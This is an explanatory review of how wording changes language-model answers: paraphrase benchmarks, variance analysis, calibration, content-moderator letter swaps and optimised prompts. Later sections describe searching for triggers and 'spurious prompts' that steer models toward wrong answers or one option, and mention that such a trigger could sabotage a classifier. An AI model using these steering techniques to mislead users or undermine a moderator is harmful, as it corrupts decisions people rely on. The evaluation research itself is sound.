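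SimpleQA provides better evidence against the sceptics. A faulty paraphrase can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the graders still expect the answer to the original question, but it will rarely do the reverse. Bad paraphrases can therefore hardly explain why GPT-4.1 answered correctly under at least one paraphrase for 20.4% of the questions it had originally missed (about 12.6% of all the questions).

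Variation between runs might explain some of these cases, since commercial services do not always give the same output at temperature 0. Lucky guesses might explain others. The researchers argue that one correct free-form answer is strong evidence of knowledge, because a model guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. But a model often knows part of the answer. If it knows the decade of an event and names a random year from that decade each time, it has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.9⁸). So the 12.6% shows that answers vary even when the question's meaning stays the same, but it overstates how much the model already knew.

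### Fifteen edits to multiple-choice questions

*Brittlebench*, a paper from Meta, tested two newer commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with six open models. It applied 15 edits to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA. The models wrote out their answers and software extracted the chosen letter, so log-likelihood scoring cannot have caused the drops in accuracy, though the software may have missed some answers.

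The next table shows how many points of accuracy each commercial model lost under the worst edit of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Kind of edit | What it changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typing errors, missing function words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Padding | quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 |
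| Added text | a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | vocabulary, sentence structure or free rewording | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Mean of the four | | 2.58 | 5.13 |

Each mean combines four worst cases, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Over all 15 edits, the average loss was about 1.5 points for Claude and 4.1 for GPT-5.

The Meta researchers count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. They checked the four kinds of edit most likely to fail this test: typing errors, missing function words, split words and merged words. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 edited questions, and it flagged five as having lost something essential, such as the word "of" in a statement about quantities. Three experts also judged a smaller sample.

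The figure of 99.8% for preserved meaning looks too high, however. The experts agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. If GPT-5 also accepted almost every question in the experts' sample, nearly all of the other 6% must be questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. A model that normally scores 79% would lose 0.06 × (79 − 25), or about 3 points, if it had to guess among four options on 6% of the questions. Claude lost 4.3 points with typing errors and 4.6 with missing function words, so questions whose meaning was not preserved could account for a good part of both losses.

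They cannot explain Claude's largest loss, 6.5 points, which came from runs of extra spaces. All the letters were still there and in order, so a patient reader could recover the question. But few people type like that. The typing errors were also frequent, since each word had a 50% chance of containing one by default. These edits are better evidence about badly scanned documents or corrupted text than about ordinary users' occasional typos.

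The paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, are closer to normal use. Three annotators rated them, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Of the two commercial models, Claude stayed within 0.4 points of its normal average accuracy under all three kinds of paraphrase, while GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points. Since Claude's accuracy barely changed on paraphrases from the same source, bad paraphrasing is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5's loss.

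GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, which may have made it more fragile than it is for many users. Its loss also varied a lot between benchmarks, and resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the worst paraphrase. Claude's average may have stayed steady because changes cancelled out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

Padding had a much larger effect on some open models. Quotation marks at both ends of the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 16.5. A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though some of them had similar scores before the edit.

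A smaller test on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, shows that an edit can leave a request readable but still sharply lower the score. Word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the damaged text into their programs, so a variable called "number" became "numbe r" and the program would not run. This is a real weakness, because a good programmer would have repaired the name. But failing to correct the user's spelling gives little information about whether the model could solve the problem.

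### Difficult items and unstable answers

Because the Meta researchers ran each wording only once, *Brittlebench* splits the variance in a model's results into just two parts, one from the items and one from the prompts, and the second includes any variation between runs. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model gets item i right, and p̄ the average of these shares over all items. Then

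total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)

prompt part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

item part = total variance − prompt part

An item adds the most to the part of the score variation attributed to the prompt when the model gets it right half the time, and adds nothing when the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong.

| Item | Right under | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of wordings | 0 |
| 2 | 100% of wordings | 0 |
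| 3 | 50% of wordings | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0% of wordings | 0 |

The variance due to prompts is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Average accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Prompts therefore account for 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, of the variance, and differences in item difficulty account for the other 73%.

The prompt part is only an upper bound on the effect of wording. If the model had a 50% chance of getting item 3 right on every run, whatever the wording, the formula would still give a prompt part of roughly 0.0625. The formula also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

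By this measure, prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. The share can be large even when the wording rarely changes whether a model answers correctly. If a model always gets 98 of 100 items right and gets the other two right with half of the wordings, the variance from prompts is only 0.005. But the total variance is also small, at 0.0099, so the prompts' share is 51%.

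*Same Question, Different Answers* shows the same effect in real models. The Maryland researchers report the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a question give one right answer and one wrong answer. That chance is twice the prompt part, so their GSM8K results can be converted into approximate shares.

| Model | Average accuracy | Chance that two wordings disagree | Prompts' share of variance |
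|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 8% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.4% | 17% | 42% |

Llama-3-8B is about twice as unstable as GPT-4.1, but the two have almost the same share. The chance of disagreement is the better measure of how often a user will get a different answer.

Prompts' share of the variance can also mislead on hard benchmarks. It was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, and the Meta researchers suggest that models have become so good at these tests that little else separates them. That may be true of MMLU, but guessing could have the same effect on GPQA, where the questions are very hard. If a model picked one of four options at random, it would answer each item correctly under about a quarter of the wordings. Accuracy would then hardly differ between items, and nearly all of the variance would count as prompt variance.

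### Whether reasoning helps

The Meta researchers tested whether reasoning step by step before answering makes Claude Opus 4.5 less sensitive to typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. Reasoning reduced the loss from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points, so most of the sensitivity remained.

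Both losses are much smaller than the 5.1 points Claude lost on average from the same three edits in the main test. One reason may be that this analysis pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. It also left out questions where the software could not extract an answer. If the main test counted those questions as wrong, part of Claude's loss there came from the format of its answers.

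The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only when the edits do not damage it. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored Claude's reasoning slightly lower on edited questions, and correct answers tended to come with higher-scoring reasoning. But GPT-5 could see the correct answer while scoring, so it may have been harsher on reasoning that led to a wrong one.

The Maryland study compared six Qwen3 models with and without long reasoning. On average, reasoning made them more consistent, but the effect depended on the task. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B's majority label differed from its original label.

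| Benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| SimpleQA | 15.0% | 20.5% |

By reasoning, a model can correct an arithmetic error or spot a common misconception, but it cannot recall an obscure fact it never learned. Qwen3-32B answered about 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly both with and without reasoning. Four of the six models became less consistent on SimpleQA when they reasoned.

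The same researchers also had models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, and the researchers present the method as a way to recover hidden knowledge. But several of those models mainly guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

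### Training on many wordings

Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive, usually by showing it each training example under several templates. Sadrieh examined why this works less well than expected. For 57% of the parameters being trained, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients partly cancelled them, reducing their size by about a fifth.

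Sadrieh adapted two existing methods for combining conflicting updates. The one called Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

1. For each template, keep only the largest gradient values and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values that have the same sign as the sum.

If four templates give one parameter the values 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.2. If the first step removes 0.1, the remaining values add up to a positive number, 0.7, so the method drops −0.3 and averages 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.5. This is a larger step in the same direction as most of the templates' values. The second method, Prompt-DARE, removes values at random in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

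Sadrieh measured the effect as the variance of a model's scores on each item across templates, averaged over the items. When each score is either right or wrong, this equals the prompt part in *Brittlebench*. Sadrieh also calculated it without the items that a model got wrong under every template, since a model that always fails would otherwise look perfectly steady.

In tests on four models from two families, the new methods nearly halved the variance when training could change all of a model's parameters, with little loss of accuracy. This is a clear improvement, but the models are still sensitive to the choice of template. If a model gets an item right with half of the templates, halving the variance would mean getting it right with about 85% of them, or with only about 15% if the model became more consistently wrong.

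The other training methods did not reliably reduce the variance. Simply mixing templates gave the highest accuracy. One method penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between templates, and another makes its internal representations of the same example more similar. Sadrieh found that the benefits of these two methods on the training data did not carry over to the test data. Models can therefore learn to be consistent on familiar tasks and still be sensitive to wording on new ones.

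### An experiment that would settle the point

Neither of the two large studies separates the effect of wording from variation between runs, because both ran each wording only once. They also leave some doubt about whether the edited questions kept their original meaning. A better experiment would start with several hundred questions and about ten paraphrases of each. People would write down the answer each paraphrase calls for without seeing the original question, and the tester would discard any paraphrase whose answer differed from the original's.

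Each model would then answer every wording about ten times, at the settings its users normally have. A judge would compare the answers by meaning, and people would grade a sample to check the judge. The judge should also record which answer the model gave, so that a change from one wrong answer to another counts too. With 500 questions, this would take 50,000 answers per model. That is several times the number in the Maryland study, which collected about 8,000 per model on GSM8K, but it would be feasible for a large laboratory.

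The analysis would compare two rates of disagreement, one between repeated runs of the same wording and one between runs of randomly drawn wordings. Take a question that a model gets right with probability 0.9 under half of its wordings and 0.5 under the other half. Two runs of the same wording disagree about whether the answer is right with an average probability of

(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.34

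If the tester draws a wording at random for each run, the average chance of a right answer is 0.7, and two runs disagree with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Only the difference, 0.08, comes from the wording.

Such a test would need to include current models, since the newest ones in these studies are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If the difference were close to zero, the sceptics would be right that most of the remaining flips are noise, although users would still get unreliable answers. If the difference stayed at several percentage points on verified paraphrases, neither the scoring nor the test's wording could explain it. Existing results suggest that such a difference is more likely to remain for obscure facts than for school mathematics. In school mathematics, the strongest models already change few of their answers, and faulty paraphrases may account for many of those changes.

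## Whether changed classifications come from a shifted threshold or from misunderstanding

Even if wording changed the answers in such an experiment, the result would not show why. The model may have understood the item or the task differently, or it may have judged every item as before and only become more likely to give one of the answers.

Suppose the label words are "positive" and "negative". A convenient score for each review is its log-odds:

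s = ln(P("positive") / P("negative"))

The model answers "positive" when the score s is above 0, so 0 is the *threshold*. If a new prompt makes the word "positive" more likely regardless of the review, it adds roughly the same amount to every score. Reviews that scored just below 0 then change from negative to positive, although the order of the reviews by score stays the same.

This invented example gives the scores of six reviews under three prompts.

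| Review | True class | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | positive | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | positive | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | negative | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | negative | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | negative | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

Prompt A gets all six reviews right. Prompts B and C each get two wrong, so they have the same flip rate and the same accuracy. But B only adds 1.2 to every score, so a tester who moves the threshold to 1.2 gets all six right again. Under C, review 5, which is negative, scores higher than two of the positive reviews, so no threshold gets all six right.

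A tester can therefore tell the two kinds of failure apart by checking whether the ranking of items by score stays the same when the prompt changes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores measures this without correct labels. With labels, the tester can also compute the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 for prompts A and B and 7/9 (about 0.78) for C.

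A faulty paraphrase or variation between runs can also reorder items, so a changed ranking does not prove misunderstanding. The tester still needs the controls from the earlier sections and access to the label probabilities or a good substitute for them.

### Contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of the instability of OpenAI's GPT-3 to shifts of this kind. Their prompts contained a few worked examples, and with a small version of GPT-3, reordering four examples could change accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

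The model showed three biases. It favoured labels that were common among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When three positive examples came before one negative example, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. In a task with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues show the probability the model gave to "positive" for individual reviews. The model called too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. The model could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had shifted its probabilities towards "positive".

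Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled data. *Contextual calibration* estimates the shift without any:

1. Replace the item with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label word.
2. For a real item, divide each label's probability by the value from the first step.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the larger.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.39 and 0.61, so the review's classification changes from positive to negative. This happens because the model's probability for "positive" was lower with the review than with "N/A", even though it was above 0.5 in both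 cases.

With two classes, this is the same as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Contextual calibration can't change the order of the items, so any accuracy it recovers on a two-class task had been lost because the threshold shifted.

The table gives some of the average accuracies that Zhao and colleagues reported.

| Task | GPT-3 version | Worked examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
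| News topics | 175 billion parameters | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Entailment | 2.7 billion | 8 | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| Entailment | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

These gains are of historical interest, since GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, but the contrast between tasks is still informative. On film reviews, the small model had scored close to chance only because of its threshold. On entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it stayed close to chance after calibration. It may have been unable to tell the two classes apart, or the method may have picked a poor threshold.

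The second explanation is plausible because no input is entirely free of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that when "N/A" fills both slots of an entailment template, the model leans towards "entailment" because the two texts match. The choice of filler also affects accuracy on single texts. On film reviews, Zhao and colleagues got 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the filler and 79.4% with "the man."

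### Preferences among answer labels

Newer instruction-following models can still favour certain labels. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 such models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU questions and told them to reply with only the label of the option they chose. Average accuracy was 42.2% when the options were labelled with letters, 63.1% with numbers and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

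Most of this gap probably comes from how the models formatted their answers, not from shifted thresholds or misunderstood questions. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so "A. Bladder" would be marked wrong if the label was "A". One Phi-3 model scored 64.4% with number labels and 0.03% with letter labels. Choosing letters at random would have scored about 25%, so the model must have been writing something other than a bare letter.

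Lim and Lim also ran a test with the text of the options removed, so any valid label would be right about a quarter of the time. The models averaged 23.3% with numbers but only 13.9% with letters, which suggests that more than two fifths of their replies with letters were not valid labels. Failing to give a bare label is a failure to follow an instruction, but it isn't a change in what the model knows. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored between 78.7% and 79.9% with all three kinds of label.

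### Swapping the letters in a content moderator

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides a cleaner test because nearly all the models' replies had a valid format. Each model acts as a content moderator and chooses either (A) to flag the content as unsafe or (B) not to flag it. The items come from seven existing safety benchmarks, about 200 from each, and roughly half are harmful. Hu separately reports the *false-alarm rate* (the share of harmless items that the model flags) and the *miss rate* (the share of harmful items that it does not flag).

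Hu then swapped the meanings of the two letters or reworded the policy for four models and three benchmarks. XSTest contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. Ethics contains descriptions of moral and immoral actions, and WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, some written to deceive a moderator. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate.

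| Model and benchmark | Original | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.46 | 0.30 / 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.50 |

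Llama flagged almost every request in XSTest under the original prompt, and its accuracy was about 52%. Its accuracy rose to 82% after the swap, so the model could distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones far better than the original result suggested. Gemma's errors on Ethics changed from mostly false alarms to mostly misses.

Llama and Gemma flagged less when "flag" moved from (A) to (B), so they seem to favour (A), while OLMo seems to favour (B). The swap probably also changed which option came first, so these may be preferences for a position rather than a letter. The swap reversed which kind of error was more common in four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and the rewording did so in one.

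Hu does not report whether the items kept their order, but the error rates allow a partial check. If only the threshold moves, false alarms and misses cannot both rise or both fall. A moderator that flags more readily catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Of the 24 comparisons with the original prompt, 22 are consistent with a change in threshold alone.

One of the two exceptions is tiny. In the clearer one, on WildGuard, swapping the letters lowered both of Llama's error rates. Moving a threshold could not do that, so some items must have changed rank. Items may also have changed rank in the other 22 comparisons, because two error rates can move in opposite directions even when the ranking changes. The results suggest that threshold shifts explain much of the effect, but measuring how much would require the item scores under each prompt. The four models are also small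 and date from 2024.

### A reworded medical question

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) changed the vocabulary or sentence structure of questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the medical model BioBERT, on 100 samples for each kind of change. Changing the vocabulary lowered the share of valid responses by 2 to 3 points, and changing the structure lowered it by 5 to 6.

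In the study's main example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model originally diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose pulmonary oedema after a change of structure. Alkaeed attributes this to the model misjudging the clinical signs, but gives no probabilities for the options. If the two diagnoses had nearly equal probabilities at first, a small shift towards one option's letter would be enough to change the answer. Misreading would be the more likely explanation if the first diagnosis had originally had a probability close to 1.

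The averages cannot show which explanation is right either. Alkaeed defines the main measure as the share of valid responses but treats the same sort of figures as accuracy in the conclusion. Some edits may also have changed the meaning. One of the study's synonym examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument).

Alkaeed also cites a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues, in which reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%. That is much less than the swings in Hu's small models, but many answers can change even when overall accuracy falls only slightly.

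### Evidence of misunderstanding

Some failures are harder to explain by a shifted threshold. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models use the meaning of an instruction. They wrote more than 30 templates for an entailment task before they saw any results. Some templates described the task properly, some asked for a different task, some contained an irrelevant sentence, and some had no instruction. They also tried 13 sets of label words. Most of the models then learned from 4 to 256 labelled examples.

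Misleading templates gave more mixed results than irrelevant ones, which worked as well as proper instructions. Several models did about as well with a template that asked whether one sentence paraphrased the other, and others did with one that asked whether the text was sports news. But every model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading template.

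T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, was tested on entailment without any examples. It scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper entailment question. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model following the instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. A shifted threshold cannot turn a judgement of grammar into one of entailment, so T0++ was evidently doing a familiar task instead of the one in the template.

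The label words mattered more than the instruction. With 32 examples, the smallest model's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. An irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as label words often worked much better than a proper question with "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick consider the objection that the models may have ignored the instructions. If so, all the templates should have worked equally well, but those with no instruction were far worse. The text in the template affected the models, but they didn't consistently follow its instructions.

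Their argument also relied on a guess about people, and half of it was wrong. They doubted that a person could score 72% on entailment when the only instruction was a complaint about grammatical inflections. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave similar templates to online workers and chose sentence pairs for which the misleading task and entailment had opposite answers. When the instruction was irrelevant, the workers scored 79% on entailment. Doing the obvious task in that situation is therefore not a sign of misunderstanding.

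When instructions were misleading, people followed them as written, while the models T0++ and Flan-T5 usually kept judging entailment. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its behaviour varied a lot between templates. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while GPT-4 always judged entailment instead.

### Whether newer models follow unusual instructions

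Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a similar test on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They told the models to choose a wrong option, name the opposite sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their measure counts only items that the model gets right under the normal instruction:

failure rate = (items still given the normal answer) / (items right under the normal instruction)

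If a model normally gets 80 items right and still gives the normal answer to 20 of them, its failure rate is 25%. On reading questions for middle-school pupils, the failure rate was 95.7% for the smallest model and 4.2% for the largest. On a set of science questions, the corresponding rates were 79.8% and 0.5%.

The smallest models were therefore still doing what T0++ did, while the largest mostly followed the instructions. But larger models did not do better on every dataset. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model had the highest normal accuracy but a higher failure rate than the 9-billion-parameter model. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which also tests instructions that conflict with training habits, reports that models frequently ignore an instruction to avoid bullet points.

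A model that obeys an instruction to name the opposite sentiment must reverse its ranking of the reviews, which a shifted threshold can't do. A shifted threshold can still make the failure rate misleading. A model that answered "negative" to every review would have a failure rate of about 50% on balanced data, and a tester might conclude that it obeyed half the time. The test covers only one family of models, and for sentiment and multiple choice it takes the answer from the first token, so the model can't reason before answering.

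In the example of six reviews, prompt C changed the ranking although the task stayed the same. T0++ and the smallest Qwen models failed in the opposite way, by continuing to do the same task when the instruction called for a different one. A full check therefore needs both a rewording, which should not change the ranking, and a change of task, which should.

### Why a threshold error still matters

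A person whose harmless message disappears gains nothing from the fact that the moderator ranked it correctly. A deployed classifier acts on its labels, and the cost of a shift depends on where it is used. Hu measures the cost as

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. With Gemma's WildGuard results, swapping the letters has opposite effects in two invented settings.

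| Setting | Original | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful, a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 30% harmful, a miss costs ten times as much | 0.54 | 0.94 |

A misplaced threshold can also weaken human review. Moderation services may send a person the items on which the model is least confident, which are those closest to the threshold. If the threshold is wrong, the model can be confident about many of its mistakes. When Hu removed the least confident half of the items, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%, but Llama's fell only from 46% to 33%.

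Threshold errors are usually easier to fix than misunderstandings. A developer can label a few hundred items, choose a new threshold using half of them and check it on the other half, but has to repeat this whenever the prompt or the model changes. Temperature scaling, a common method for making a model's confidence more realistic, can't correct threshold errors because it divides every log-odds score by the same positive number, which leaves each score on the same side of 0.

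If the model favours one answer letter over the other, the developer can also ask each question twice, with the letters swapped, and average the two scores for "flag". For example, if the model adds 0.8 to whichever answer is labelled (A), an item with a true score of −0.3 gets 0.5 when "flag" is (A) and −1.1 when it is (B). The average is −0.3, so the preference cancels out, but the model has to run twice for each question.

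## Whether an optimised prompt reveals behaviour or creates it

Hu's content moderators changed many of their verdicts when two answer letters swapped meanings, and nobody had searched for a prompt with that effect. An algorithm that tries thousands of prompts and keeps whatever moves the score can find much larger effects, but it may also find a prompt that contains the answer. If a search gets a model to name the right city, the model may have known the city or the prompt may have supplied it. Similarly, a prompt that makes a model fail may expose a weakness or amount to an instruction to fail.

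Researchers first tackled this problem with facts, because there they could compare a trained model with one that knew nothing.

### Facts retrieved from an untrained model

In LAMA, a test from 2019, a model fills in blanks in statements of fact. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. People wrote one template for each of 41 relations, and the model scores a point if it gives "Florence" the highest probability in the blank after "Dante was born in". Jiang and colleagues pointed out that a single template gives only a lower bound on what a model has learned, so researchers searched for better templates. Even the best template misses some facts, according to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024).

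The searches learned from a separate set of facts that did not appear in the test. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that patterns in those facts still helped predict the test answers, even though knowing where Dante was born doesn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. For example, "French" was the right answer for 60% of the questions about people's native language. Without using a language model, a program that always gave the most common answer from the training facts got 17.3% of LAMA right, and one that also looked at the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. The second program had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

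To find out whether optimised prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran a control:

1. Take BERT and set all its parameters to random values, so that it contains no facts.
2. Optimise a prompt for each relation on the training facts, as for the trained model.
3. Count how many of the test facts the untrained model gets right.

They did this with AutoPrompt, which searches for tokens, and with their own method, OptiPrompt, which learns vectors.

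| Prompt | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.6% | not tested |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |

With learned vectors, a model that contained no factual information gave the right answer for about a fifth of the facts. Nearly all of its correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. For example, it scored 72.3% on naming the continent a place is on by always answering "Antarctica", which is correct for 72.3% of the places in the test. Trained BERT scored only 25.4% on the same test with the hand-written template. The prompt must have picked up the answer "Antarctica" from the facts used to train it, since the model had no information about the continent.

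A learned prompt has plenty of room for this. Five vectors of 768 numbers each give the algorithm 3,840 numbers to adjust. Five ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 carry at most 5 × log₂(30,000), or about 74 bits. That is far too few to list hundreds of birthplaces, but enough to pick out one common answer, which takes only about 15 bits.

AutoPrompt's zero therefore doesn't rule out that its prompts create behaviour, because its search may have been too hard with random weights. For the positions that people held, AutoPrompt found the prompt "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and trained BERT then answered "bishop" for every person in the test. This scored 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written template. A readable prompt can have a similar effect if someone chooses it by its score. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop"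 answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

BERT may know some of the facts that a guess also gets right, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 does not show that it knows only 30.9% of all the facts. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the facts into "easy" ones, which simple models could predict from the training data, and "hard" ones, which were the rest.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
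| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the hand-written templates on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its advantage could have come from its training data. OptiPrompt gained almost 9 points on hard facts, which suggests that it also brought out knowledge that the hand-written templates had missed. However, some of the hard facts may follow patterns that the simple models overlooked, and both methods placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

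*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it, which a single accuracy score does not. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, such as the original source text cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact if it can recall it under every phrasing. A successful optimised prompt is at most evidence that the model encodes the fact, and only if the prompt itself did not supply the answer.

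### A matching control for failures

An untrained model already gets nearly everything wrong, so a tester cannot simply count its errors. But the reasoning behind the control still applies, because the tester needs to know how well the same search would do if the model lacked the supposed weakness.

Suppose a search finds a trigger that makes a sentiment model label 95% of positive reviews negative. The easiest check is to add the trigger to negative reviews too. If the model labels every review negative, the trigger selects one answer, like the "bishop" prompt, and reveals little about how the model classifies reviews. It would still be useful to someone trying to sabotage the classifier. The tester can also run the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search reaches 95% there as well, its success did not depend on anything the model had learned.

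For written answers, a better control is to search for something arbitrary. Li and colleagues' investigator elicited 85.2% of a list of common misconceptions, including the one about bites and vampires. It could also be tested on equally specific falsehoods that nobody believes, such as that a bite turns people into trees. If it elicited 80% of those too, its score would mostly measure how easily it can make a model produce any given statement. If it elicited only 20%, most of the difference between the two scores would be due to the misconceptions themselves. Even then, some of the answers might be fiction, as the vampire story was.

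A direct command is another useful comparison, because it shows what the model does when openly asked for the failure. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with prompts meant to be unrelated to the task. A language model proposed the prompts, and a filter rejected any containing task-related words. Depending on the goal, the search favoured prompts that produced right answers, wrong answers or the choice of option A. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B produced the targeted result on GPQA. The search for gibberish prompts was restricted to mostly meaningless strings.

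| Goal | Direct command | Apparently unrelated prompt | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 71.1% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| Option A | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

The result for wrong answers on GPQA is less impressive than it looks, because the questions have four options and guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. On OpenBookQA, which is much easier, the unrelated prompt made the same model answer 81% of questions wrong, although it normally gets about 95% right. Guessing would again produce only 75% wrong answers, so the model must have been avoiding some right ones.

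But the search instructions suggest why. To get wrong answers, Batorski and colleagues told the prompt-writing model to evoke misdirection, and to get option A, they told it to use themes of primacy. A capable model could take either theme as a hint about how to answer. Gibberish scored much lower on option A, which fits this explanation because gibberish can't hint at anything very clearly. Batorski and colleagues show that their prompts are no closer in meaning to the task descriptions than random text is. That rules out disguised descriptions of the task, but the prompts could still be disguised requests to fail at it.

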